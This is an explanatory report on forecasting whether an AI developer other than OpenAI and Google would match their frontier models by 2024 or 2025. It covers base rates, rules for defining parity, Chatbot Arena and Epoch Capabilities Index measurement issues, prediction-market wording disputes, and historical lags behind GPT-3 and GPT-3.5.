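# Estimating whether a third AI lab would match OpenAI and Google by 2025: base rates and how to use them

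## The question as it stood at the end of 2023

In December 2023 the most capable AI model available to the public was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March of that year. Google had just announced a rival, Gemini, but had not yet released its largest version. Forecasters asked whether a developer other than OpenAI and Google (a "third lab") would have a model as good as theirs by the end of 2024 or, failing that, by the end of 2025.

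The question has a short history, involves a handful of labs and resolves on a set date. This makes it a fair test of the forecaster's most basic tool, the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before.

### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability publicly available at a given date. In 2023 that meant large language models, which learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text and which developers then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, uses the term for general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Its examples are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, so by that generous standard a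 third lab was already on the frontier. The forecasting question is stricter, because being near the best does not count as matching it.

The policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) uses a second definition, which reserves the term for highly capable models that could plausibly pose severe risks to public safety. A forecast of whether one lab will catch another needs the capability definition, but the frontier moves under either one. This is still true in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. A lab can therefore improve a great deal in a year and still be just as far behind.

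### Why GPT-4 was the yardstick

GPT-4 became the yardstick because its lead was so large. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 also got 86.4% on MMLU, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) with multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. The best outside language model OpenAI cited scored 70.7%, and the best system tuned specifically for the benchmark scored 75.2%. Both came from Google, which had the next-best published results in March 2023 and was more than ten points behind.

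OpenAI also withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, training method and the contents of its training data, citing competition and safety. This mattered to forecasters as much as to rivals, because outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's lead came from spending or from unpublished know-how. A rich competitor could close a spending gap on a fairly predictable schedule, but there was no such schedule for working out what OpenAI had not published.

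### Google's half-arrival

Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, and Demis Hassabis, who ran its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced Gemini, Google's answer to OpenAI's models, on 6 December in *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023). Gemini came in three sizes: Nano for phones, Pro for general use, and Ultra for the hardest tasks. Google put Pro into its chatbot, Bard, the same day. Ultra was to follow "early next year", after safety checks and more training, so at the end of December the public had only Google's claims about its performance.

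Google said that Gemini Ultra beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 benchmarks and was the first model to outscore human experts on MMLU, with 90.0%. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), makes the lead look narrower. Ultra scored 90.0% by writing 32 worked answers to each question, with the consensus answer used where agreement was strong enough. GPT-4 scored 87.3% under the same procedure. In the standard test, where the model sees five example questions and then answers once, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. Ultra led by 53.2% to 52.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems and by 83.6% to 83.1% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Its only wide lead over GPT-4 on the main text benchmarks was in writing short Python programs, 74.4% to 67.0%.

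On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, Ultra scored more than seven points below GPT-4. That gap might mean little, because Google's researchers found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages matching the benchmark's training set raised Ultra to 96.0% on a version of the test where GPT-4 scored 92.3%. If a hundred steps can do that, a half-point gap between two companies' models, on tests that one of them ran, is weak evidence of which model is better. The safest reading of December 2023 is that Google had probably built a model close to GPT-4, and that nobody outside the company could confirm it yet.

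### The standings, and the other contenders

The best independent comparison came from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by users' votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how it works. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer, the visitor votes for the better answer, and only then does the site reveal which models they were. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, reproduced the leaderboard of 22 December 2023, and these are its main entries:

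| Model | Developer | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 1243 |
| GPT-4, March version | OpenAI | 1192 |
| GPT-4, June version | OpenAI | 1158 |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | 1149 |
| Claude 2.0 | Anthropic | 1131 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Mistral | 1121 |
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | 1117 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June version | OpenAI | 1117 |
| Gemini Pro | Google | 1111 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 01.AI | 1110 |
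| Llama 2 70B chat | Meta | 1077 |

OpenAI held the first three places on *Chatbot Arena*, a site run by the research group LMSYS, and Anthropic held the next two. Claude 1 trailed GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest version, by 94 points, the original March version of GPT-4 by 43, and the June version by only 9. On the site's chess-style scale, a lead of *d* points corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so voters would prefer the OpenAI model about 63%, 56% and 51% of the time, respectively. It was unclear why the June version rated below the March one. In its 7 December update, LMSYS said that voters might really prefer the older version, but also that the mix of users might have changed over the summer, or that the older version might have missed the comparisons with newer models.

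Anthropic's ratings in the table fell with each new release, so a steady flow of new models doesn't prove that a lab is catching up, at least on this measure. Gemini Pro, Google's strongest publicly available model, rated below Anthropic's models and Mistral's, though its rating was new because Google had opened the model to developers only on 13 December. For a third lab trying to match both leaders, OpenAI was still much harder to match than Google, at least until Gemini Ultra came out.

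The third labs trailed by more on exam-style tests than in the votes. In Google's comparison, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, Inflection-2 79.6%, Claude 2 78.5%, Grok-1 73.0% and Llama 2 68.0%, though test conditions differed somewhat between models. Yet on the Python test Claude 2 scored 70.0%, three points above OpenAI's published score for GPT-4. Someone could therefore have claimed parity in 2023 by picking a favorable test, so forecasters have to choose the measure before they make the forecast.

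A contender here is any lab other than OpenAI and Google that is trying to build a frontier model, whether or not it succeeds. Anthropic was the closest by users' votes. With Claude 2.1, it had concentrated on handling long documents (about 150,000 words at a time) and making fewer false statements (*Introducing Claude 2.1*, 2023). Meta offered Llama 2 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters. Mistral, a Paris start-up that had released its first model only in September, already had the best-rated open-weight model, Mixtral. Elon Musk's xAI had Grok-1, which it conceded was worse than models built with far more data and computing power, such as GPT-4. Inflection, a Californian start-up, had the highest MMLU score of the group. In China, 01.AI's open-weight Yi-34B had drawn roughly level with GPT-3.5, and bigger companies such as Baidu had their own models.

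This list could have been drawn up at the time. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November, lists the companies that attended, including all five Western contenders as well as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Whether a third lab matched OpenAI and Google would determine whether businesses that wanted the best models had one or two suppliers or a competitive market. The governments at Bletchley were planning to test the next generation of models, and the outcome would also determine how many companies they had to watch and how many would have to agree for any shared restraint to hold.

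On the last day of 2023, the programmer Simon Willison published *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, which included a section headed "We don't yet know how to build GPT-4". No alternative was better, Gemini Ultra was not yet available to try, and Willison was surprised that nobody had beaten a model that was almost a year old. He concluded that OpenAI must have substantial tricks it had not shared. But his review also showed that other labs were making progress. A year earlier, only OpenAI had released a generally useful language model. Now Willison could name eleven other organisations with models better than GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, and he noted that Mistral's team was also working to beat GPT-4.

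So the number of labs trying to catch up was growing fast, but none had succeeded, and it was unclear which fact should weigh more. Whether nine and a half months without a match was as long as it sounds in AI depends on how long catching up usually takes. We can't learn that from Willison's surprise or the leaderboard.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, an event has happened in comparable past cases. The reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster treats as comparable.

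Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. The customer can study the plan, which looks sensible, and conclude that six weeks is about right, or ask how the builder's last twenty kitchens went. If six of the twenty were ready on time, the base rate is 6/20, or 30%, and that is a sensible first estimate. If the cupboards are already in the warehouse, and late cupboards caused several of the earlier delays, that might raise the estimate to 40% or 45%. It would hardly raise it to 90%, because the fourteen late kitchens presumably had sensible plans too.

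The main reason to start with the record of past cases is that it includes the effects of unplanned setbacks, such as a burst pipe or an electrician with flu during a renovation, while a plan lists only the steps that have to go right. The record also gives forecasters a baseline for weighing the details of the current case. In December 2023, those details included Mistral's speed, OpenAI's secrecy, and Google's arrival with all its resources and a half-point lead. A forecaster who starts with these details has nothing to compare them to when deciding how much each should count, and will tend to give the most vivid one too much weight.

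The weak spot of a base rate is the choice of reference class. Someone estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take could count the builder's past kitchens, every kitchen in the city that year, or every building job of any kind. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but has fewer members. A forecaster can also pick a class that favors one answer, even unintentionally. For example, the class "third labs that have tried to match GPT-4" gives a base rate of zero, because none had succeeded by the end of 2023, but that only restates that the event had not happened yet. A class of earlier leading models, with a count of how long each one's lead lasted, could at least support either answer. Forecasters usually guard against this bias by preferring the simplest class they can state in a sentence, choosing it before calculating the rate, and trying several classes to see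 whether they roughly agree. The whole history of language models was only a few years long, so any rate will rest on a handful of cases and deserves a wide margin of error.

The forecast involves six steps. The forecaster first defines the event by deciding what counts as matching OpenAI and Google and fixing the closing dates, 31 December 2024 and 31 December 2025. The second step is to collect the record of earlier developers that tried to catch up with earlier leaders, including those that failed. The third is to calculate a probability from that record, and the fourth is to adjust it for the contenders' particular circumstances, such as their money, computing power and people. The forecast is dated 31 December 2023 and may use nothing that came later. The fifth step is to score the forecast against the outcome, including later results such as Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's next model, taking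 the top spot in Chatbot Arena within months. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* reported that result. In the sixth step, the forecaster adds the new cases to the record and uses it for the next question of the same kind.

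## Deciding what counts as parity

The claim "A third lab will match OpenAI and Google by 2025" leaves at least six things open, and the same events can make it true or false depending on how a forecaster fills them in.

### What the sentence leaves open

The most important choice is whether the threshold for parity is fixed or moving. Under a fixed threshold, parity means matching GPT-4 as OpenAI released it in March 2023, however far the leaders have since advanced. Under a moving threshold, it means matching the best public models of both OpenAI and Google on the day of comparison. A fixed threshold gets easier to reach every month as chips get cheaper and know-how spreads, so the main uncertainty is when a third lab will reach it. A moving threshold may never get easier, because the leaders are building their next models too. The fixed threshold is the right one for estimating how many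 companies will be able to sell GPT-4-level AI, while the moving one is right for estimating whether OpenAI and Google will still be ahead of everyone else.

A moving threshold also needs a rule about timing. A third lab could lead from March to May and be behind again by December, which would pass a test that accepts a match at any time in the year but fail one that checks only the closing date. The result of a single-day test can also depend heavily on when labs release models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), run by the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into one score per model. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best public model at the start of December 2024 was OpenAI's o1-mini, at 136.64. On 17 December, OpenAI released o1, which scores 142.67. That raised the top score by six points two weeks before the closing date, more than it had risen in the fifteen months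 after GPT-4 came out.

"By 2025" can mean before 1 January 2025 or by the end of 2025. The early deadline gives contenders one year from the date of the forecast, and the late one gives them two. If, for example, the chance of a match were 40% in each year, the total chance would be 40% by the early deadline and 64% by the late one.

Matching "OpenAI and Google" might mean matching both or only one of them. On a single scale, matching both means matching whichever is better. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.67, and Google's best released model in the same figures, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.16. Requiring a lab to match only one of the two would have lowered the threshold by about 7.5 points.

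Companies also announce models before releasing them. At the end of 2023, Gemini Ultra had been announced but not released. OpenAI's o3 was in the same position a year later. Epoch AI lists it as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Counting announcements would have raised the bar on 31 December 2024 from 143 to about 147, o3's score. Public release is the better test because it lets outsiders check the model. A model counts as public if ordinary customers can use it, free or paid, or download it.

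The remaining choice is whose scores to use. Developers publish their own on release day and can choose which ones to show. Independent tests avoid this problem but come weeks to months later (Amin, 2026, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*). A model released on 26 December, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek's V3 was in 2024, will have almost no independent scores by the end of the year. The simplest fix is to require the model's release by the closing date but accept test results published afterwards.

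### Single benchmarks

The most obvious way to compare two models is to give them the same exam. In 2023 that exam was usually MMLU, which has two problems as a test of parity.

One problem is saturation, which means the best models score so close to the maximum that the test stops separating them. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and because some of the answer keys are wrong or ambiguous, even a perfect model would fall short of 100%. That leaves perhaps ten points for all later progress. A contender could match the leaders on MMLU while remaining well behind on harder work that MMLU doesn't test. Newer tests saturate too. Amin found that the top five scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, were within 1.3 percentage points of each other, while the same five models' scores on a hard science test spanned 9.1 points.

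The other problem is unequal prompting, where the two models answer under different conditions, as in Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. On the same questions, Ultra led by 3.6 points, led by 2.7 or trailed by 2.7, depending on the settings. A forecaster who wrote only "matches GPT-4 on MMLU" would not have known which result to use.

Evaluation settings can change a model's score even when nobody is trying to make it come out ahead. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and its average can differ from the score someone else reports for the same model. Epoch AI attributes such differences to evaluation settings but often can't trace them to a particular setting, because testers leave out the prompt they used or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

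### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena avoids unequal prompting because both models get the same question from the same visitor, but problems arise when it turns visitors' votes into a rating.

The site began with the Elo system from chess. After each vote the winner gains points and the loser drops points, with larger changes for upsets:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one vote can move a rating. Because the ratings change after every vote, recent votes count for more. That suits a chess player who is improving, but not a language model with fixed parameters. In December 2023 Chiang and colleagues therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make the whole record of votes most likely, so the order of the votes no longer matters. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

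Suppose model A wins 55 of 100 votes against model B, loses 35 and ties 10. Counting each tie as half a win, A's win rate is 60%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. With only 100 votes, the 95% interval for that lead runs from about 6 points to about 140. Ten thousand votes in the same proportions would narrow it to between 64 and 77. The Arena team estimates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of the recorded votes, allowing repeats, and refitting the ratings to see how much they vary.

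Those intervals account only for chance variation in the votes, not for changes in who visits the site, what visitors ask, or how a company has quietly altered a model it hosts. GPT-4 Turbo's rating rose 26 points in about two weeks, from 1217 in the Arena's update of 7 December 2023 to 1243 on the leaderboard of 22 December. That rise is almost three times the gap between GPT-4's June version and Claude 1.

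Length, layout and a friendly tone can also win votes, because most visitors don't check whether an answer is right. In August 2024 the operators began to publish ratings that adjust for answer length and formatting, which changed the rankings of several well-known models.

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how much style could raise an Arena rating. Meta advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the rated model was an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the version people could download, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. The site's operators, by then called LMArena, said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their policies. When they added the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd. Maverick was also well behind on benchmarks, with an Epoch AI score of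 133.03, compared with 144.63 for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Someone scoring a forecast on the day of Meta's release could have recorded a near-match by a third lab based on a model that the public couldn't get. A parity rule should therefore require that the rated version be the one available to the public.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines many tests to try to get around saturation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. The idea comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

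Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the details. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score should rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Gains shrink as a benchmark saturates, so a rise in capability from 165 to 175 would add only about 1.4 percentage points on ARC-AGI, compared with 47 from 140 to 150.

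Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores it has. This works because the tests overlap. An old model and a new one with no test in common can still be compared if a middling model shares an easy test with the old one and a hard test with the new one. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, sits at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 sits at 150. To get a score, a model needs at least four results that are neither very high nor very low. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

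The scale has no natural unit, but when Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete. By that comparison, a one-point gap is small and a ten-point gap is very large.

The index has the same faults as the tests it combines. Some scores come from developers, who may have picked favorable ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report unfavorable results too. Developers can also tune models for well-known benchmarks, which would raise the models' scores on both those benchmarks and the ECI.

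The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection. It compares the ECI to IQ and argues that the index's steps are equal only because the statistical model makes them so, and that scoring well on benchmarks is not quite the same as being capable. This is a serious problem for measuring how much better one model is than another. It matters less for parity, where the forecaster mainly needs to know which model is ahead, although even a ranking can be wrong if benchmarks favor one lab's strengths.

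There is also a possible conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind funded the paper and that some of its researchers collaborated on it, and Google is one of the two companies a third lab would have to match. Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product. The index's code is public, so outsiders can at least check the calculation.

### GPT-4 against itself

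Measurement error is easiest to see in two versions of one model, GPT-4 of March 2023 and its June update. Epoch AI re-estimates all its scores as new data come in, so a score means little without its date. These are the figures for both versions, with intervals in brackets, from late May 2026 (Epoch AI), July 2026 (Epoch AI) and September 2026 (Epoch AI):

| Date of ECI snapshot | GPT-4, March version | GPT-4, June version |
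|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 125.96 (121.50 to 133.96) | 121.80 (119.11 to 125.67) |
| July 2026 | 125.82 (121.38 to 133.35) | 121.73 (118.41 to 125.17) |
| September 2026 | 126.19 (120.78 to 130.06) | 121.92 (115.98 to 124.24) |

The choice of GPT-4 version matters much more than the re-estimates, which move neither version's score by more than 0.4 points. In the May snapshot, the March version scores 125.96 and the June version 121.80, a gap of 4.16 points. A contender that scores between them has matched "GPT-4" only if the forecaster meant the June version. Meta's Llama 3-70B, from April 2024, falls between the two versions in the September snapshot, with a score of 122.56.

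The intervals are wider than the gap between the versions. For the May snapshot, Epoch AI used the bootstrap again, redrawing benchmark scores instead of votes and refitting the index each time. With a different draw of results, GPT-4's score could plausibly fall anywhere from 121.50 to 133.96, a range that includes the June version's 121.80. Under the newer method in Epoch AI's documentation, an interval has a 90% probability of containing the model's true score, provided the statistical model is right. The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no interval under this method because every other score is measured relative to theirs. Neither kind of interval accounts for errors that all the scores share, such as those caused by developers generally reporting their better results.

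Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal. If the refits that raise one model's score also raise the other's, their order can be clearer than the intervals suggest. Epoch AI therefore compares models within each redrawn set of results. When it measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier in early 2026, it counted a model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the redraws. The average lag was four months by that definition, but six months when Epoch required a strictly higher score.

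The two main measures can also give different thresholds. On Chatbot Arena at the end of 2023, GPT-4 Turbo led the March version of GPT-4 by 51 points, enough for voters to prefer it about 57% of the time. On the ECI, in the September 2026 snapshot, Turbo scores 125.98, slightly below the March version. So on the day of the forecast, the fixed and moving thresholds were practically the same by benchmarks but noticeably different by votes.

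### Two markets that turned on their wording

Manifold is a website where people bet, mostly with play money, on questions that other users write. The writer of a question usually decides how it resolves. Two of its questions about 2024 were close to the subject of this report, and the outcomes of both depended heavily on the questions' terms.

Manifold's *Will there be an AI language model that strongly surpasses ChatGPT* was a market on whether a competitor's model would pull clearly ahead of every OpenAI model before the end of the year. Popularity alone was not enough, and a model that was "undoubtedly" the most accurate and capable would count even if few people used it, as long as some members of the public had access. But if people disputed which model was better, a large lead in popularity would decide the question. With several labs close together, there would nearly always be a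 dispute, and ChatGPT had by far the most users, so the tie-break gave OpenAI a big advantage.

The creator originally worded the question with "surpasses", then added "strongly" in mid-2024, after traders had begun to ask whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already good enough. The creator preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet for language tasks but noted that OpenAI still led Chatbot Arena and had about 65% of the market by one estimate. Traders also disagreed about timing. One argued that a lead at any time "before the end" of 2024 had to count, however short, while others expected a judgment at the end of the year. The creator said that an unequivocal lead would settle the question early, but that otherwise the year-end standings would decide. The market resolved No on 31 December. A trader who had correctly predicted that Anthropic would produce a model at least as good as OpenAI's could still have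 lost the bet, because the argument over how to resolve it included market share.

The other question, Manifold's *Will Google mostly catch up to OpenAI in LLM quality*, came from a prediction on the technology podcast *Hard Fork* in December 2023. It would resolve Yes if Google's best model was roughly equivalent to OpenAI's best public model on 31 December 2024 and Google's products had cut into ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market. Kevin Roose, one of the podcast's hosts, resolved it No. He judged that Google had met the first condition, since an experimental Gemini model led Chatbot Arena, but had not taken an appreciable share of ChatGPT's market.

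Some traders objected to the market-share ruling. One pointed to app downloads, more than 50 million for Gemini against more than 100 million for ChatGPT, and others argued over whether AI summaries in Google's search results should count. The question did not specify how to measure market share or how large a cut was enough. The condition that Google did meet was also open to dispute. One trader thought o1 was publicly available and better. Google had caught up on Chatbot Arena, but o1 was seven points ahead of Google's best released model on the ECI as later estimated. If Roose had judged quality by benchmarks, Google might well have failed both conditions.

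### Four rules

The rest of the forecast uses four versions of the question, all of them about capability. Users, revenue and market share play no part.

- Rule (a): a third lab matches the fixed threshold, GPT-4 of March 2023, by 31 December 2024.
- Rule (b): a third lab matches the moving threshold on at least one day in 2024.
- Rule (c): a third lab matches the moving threshold on 31 December 2024.
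- Rule (d): a third lab matches the moving threshold on 31 December 2025.

In each case, the third lab's model must be public by the cutoff date, and so must any OpenAI and Google models used to set a moving threshold. The third lab achieves a match if the publicly available version of its model scores at least as high as the threshold on the same measure. If the error is larger than the gap between two models' scores, the result should be labeled a close call, even though the rule still gives a yes or a no.

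The ECI is the main measure for checking the outcome because it draws on many tests and still separates the strongest models. Epoch AI launched it only in 2025, so a forecaster writing on 31 December 2023 could not have named it. That forecaster could have named Chatbot Arena, which is the second measure. If the two disagree, both answers should be recorded. ECI scores can be revised, so comparisons should use scores from a single snapshot. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* similarly uses the most recent official scores at the end of the year.

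The rules constrain the probabilities before any data come in. A lab that matches the leaders on 31 December 2024 has matched them on at least one day in 2024, so rule (b) must be at least as likely to be met as rule (c). Unless the leaders' best public models become worse than GPT-4, a lab that matches them has also matched GPT-4, so rule (a) must be at least as likely as rule (b). A forecaster who gives 50% to rule (c) and 40% to rule (a) has therefore made a mistake. Rule (d) has no fixed place in this order, because the extra year gives both the leaders and the labs chasing them more time to improve.

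## Collecting the record of earlier entries

To judge how likely a match with OpenAI and Google was, a forecaster needed to know how long earlier followers had taken to reach earlier leaders, under rules as close as the evidence allowed to the four that define a match. By the end of 2023 there were three leading models to use, all from OpenAI: GPT-3 (May 2020), GPT-3.5 (which most people first encountered as ChatGPT in November 2022) and GPT-4. GPT-2, from 2019, is a poor comparison because it was cheap enough for a graduate student to replicate.

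### Who caught up with GPT-3

GPT-3's followers are the best documented, because Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* covers them in detail. Ben Cottier carried out the study mostly between April and August 2022, spending about 500 hours on it and consulting around 30 experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models.

Cottier started with an existing database of machine-learning systems and selected the language models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of the amount used for GPT-3. He kept only "dense" models, which use their whole network for every word, then added models that people in the field told him about and entries from a list of Chinese systems. Chinese labs belong in any such count because, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in China's LLMs*, the top ones had begun to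 compete more directly with Western labs by building systems analogous to GPT-3.

By 1 September 2022 he had found 13 models that met his definition, including GPT-3 itself. He chose nine models to study in detail, favoring those that were most similar to GPT-3, built to copy it, or most influenced by it. Seven met the definition. He added the other two, PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, because they looked like failed attempts to build a similar model.

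The survey seems to have missed few of the well-known models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, 2022) lists seven models that followed GPT-3, and Cottier had looked at all of them. SCSP's *LLMs Tracker* (2023), a list from an American technology think tank, includes some large models that he left out, such as WuDao 2.0 from May 2021. WuDao is a sparse model, which uses only part of its network at a time. Mistral's Mixtral is also sparse, so anyone extending the record to December 2023 has to drop the requirement that models be dense.

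The table lists the nine case studies and five other models from the survey. Most of the completion dates are Cottier's estimates, and he was generally about 80% confident in his judgments about quality.

| Model | Developer | Finished | Published | Equal to GPT-3? | Case study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | about Oct 2019 | May 2020 | – | Yes |
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and partners | about Oct 2020 | Apr 2021 | No | Yes |
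| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2020 | Dec 2021 | Better | Yes |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | about May 2021 | May 2021 | Even odds | No |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about Jun 2021 | Aug 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | about Jul 2021 | Oct 2021 | Better | No |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | about Jul 2021 | Oct 2021 | Probably, in Chinese | No |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | about Sep 2021 | Dec 2021 | Probably, in Chinese | No |
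| PaLM | Google | about Nov 2021 | Apr 2022 | Better | Yes |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Jan 2022 | Feb 2022 | No | Yes |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Jan 2022 | May 2022 | Yes, later revised to no | Yes |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | by Mar 2022 | Mar 2022 | Better | Yes |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Jul 2022 | Jul 2022 | Yes, later revised to no | Yes |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu | by Aug 2022 | Aug 2022 | Probably better | No |

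Some of these judgments rest on much stronger evidence than others. DeepMind had published Gopher's results on a large set of tasks, and the model beat the best earlier result on 81% of them. Cottier inferred the quality of Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan mainly from their training computation, because the models worked in Chinese and he had no common test. Even the computation figures can be unreliable. One database listed HyperCLOVA, a Korean model, at about a sixth of GPT-3's training computation, while two rough calculations gave figures near or above GPT-3's.

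Parameter count is an even worse guide. Cottier was 90% confident that PanGu-alpha was clearly less capable than GPT-3, although it had about 207 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Its developers had trained it on roughly 40 billion tokens (word fragments), against 300 billion for GPT-3. A list sorted by parameters would nevertheless show a Chinese consortium overtaking OpenAI in April 2021.

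### Seven months or 23?

The study's headline findings are two lags behind GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model after seven months, and Meta had released an equally good one, OPT-175B, after 23 months, which researchers could download on request. Neither number is the right base rate for the question about a third lab, though someone who wanted a quick one in 2023 would probably have used one of them.

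They are not even measured in the same way. Cottier counted Gopher's seven months from the publication of GPT-3 to the end of Gopher's training, but DeepMind didn't publish anything about the model for another year. He counted OPT's 23 months from publication to publication. His best guess, which he held with low confidence, was that OpenAI had finished GPT-3 seven months before publishing it. That makes it possible to compare both followers in three ways:

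| How the lag is measured | Gopher | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 published to follower finished | 7 months | 20 months |
| GPT-3 published to follower published | 18 months | 23 months |
| GPT-3 finished to follower finished | about 14 months | about 27 months |

The gap between the two followers shrinks from 16 months to five when measured from publication to publication. Cottier also thought DeepMind's speed was unusual and would not generalize well. DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, so the seven months don't cover the whole project.

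The 23-month figure has a different problem, which is that OPT-175B was probably worse than GPT-3. Cottier treated two models as equal if one scored no more than 2% worse on their shared benchmarks. OPT was about 2% worse on average across 14 benchmarks, so it just passed. He admitted that the cutoff was somewhat arbitrary, and he had chosen it partly because Meta's paper called the two models "comparable". In January 2023 he added a note that OPT and BLOOM were both very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall, but he didn't change the original figures.

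So a careful forecaster would have replaced the 23-month lag with a longer one. Meta released its next family of models, LLaMA, to researchers in February 2023 and reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. That makes the lag to an openly released equal of GPT-3 about 33 months, ten months longer than the figure a forecaster would have copied from the summary table without reading its notes.

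### The lag to a third organisation

The forecasting question is about a lab other than OpenAI and Google. DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company, so Gopher's lag, however measured, only shows how soon Google caught up with OpenAI.

If Cottier's completion dates are right, the third organisation to build a model as good as GPT-3 was AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up. It finished Jurassic-1-Jumbo in about June 2021, a year after GPT-3's publication, though the date could be anywhere from April to August. If HyperCLOVA counts as a match, Naver was third instead, with almost the same lag.

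The order is different by publication date. AI21 Labs announced its model on 11 August 2021, 14½ months after GPT-3, while Gopher was still secret. That makes the partnership of Microsoft and Nvidia the third organisation, since it announced Megatron-Turing NLG on 11 October, 16½ months after GPT-3. The lag to the third organisation was therefore between 12 and 16½ months, or about twice the well-known figure of seven months.

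The rules for 2024 and 2025 also require a model that ordinary customers can use. AI21 Labs sold access to Jurassic-1, but DeepMind did not release Gopher to the public, and Megatron-Turing was never on general sale. The best single figure from the GPT-3 record is therefore AI21's 14½ months, the time until a developer other than OpenAI and Google offered the public a model of about the same quality. However, this figure relies on one researcher's judgment that Jurassic-1 and GPT-3 were similar, made before anything like Chatbot Arena existed.

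### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Cottier's research ended before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so a forecaster had to add the next two leaders by hand. The Arena ratings of 22 December 2023 make this fairly easy for GPT-3.5.

Anthropic was the first other lab to reach GPT-3.5's level. It released Claude 1 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, and the model's rating was 32 points above that of GPT-3.5 Turbo's June version. At that gap, voters would prefer Claude about 55% of the time. Mistral came next, in December 2023, with Mixtral, whose four-point lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo was practically a tie. Google's Gemini Pro and 01.AI's Yi-34B-Chat were rated slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo. These three models came out within about three weeks of each other, so whichever one the forecaster accepts, the third organisation reached GPT-3.5's level about 12 months after ChatGPT.

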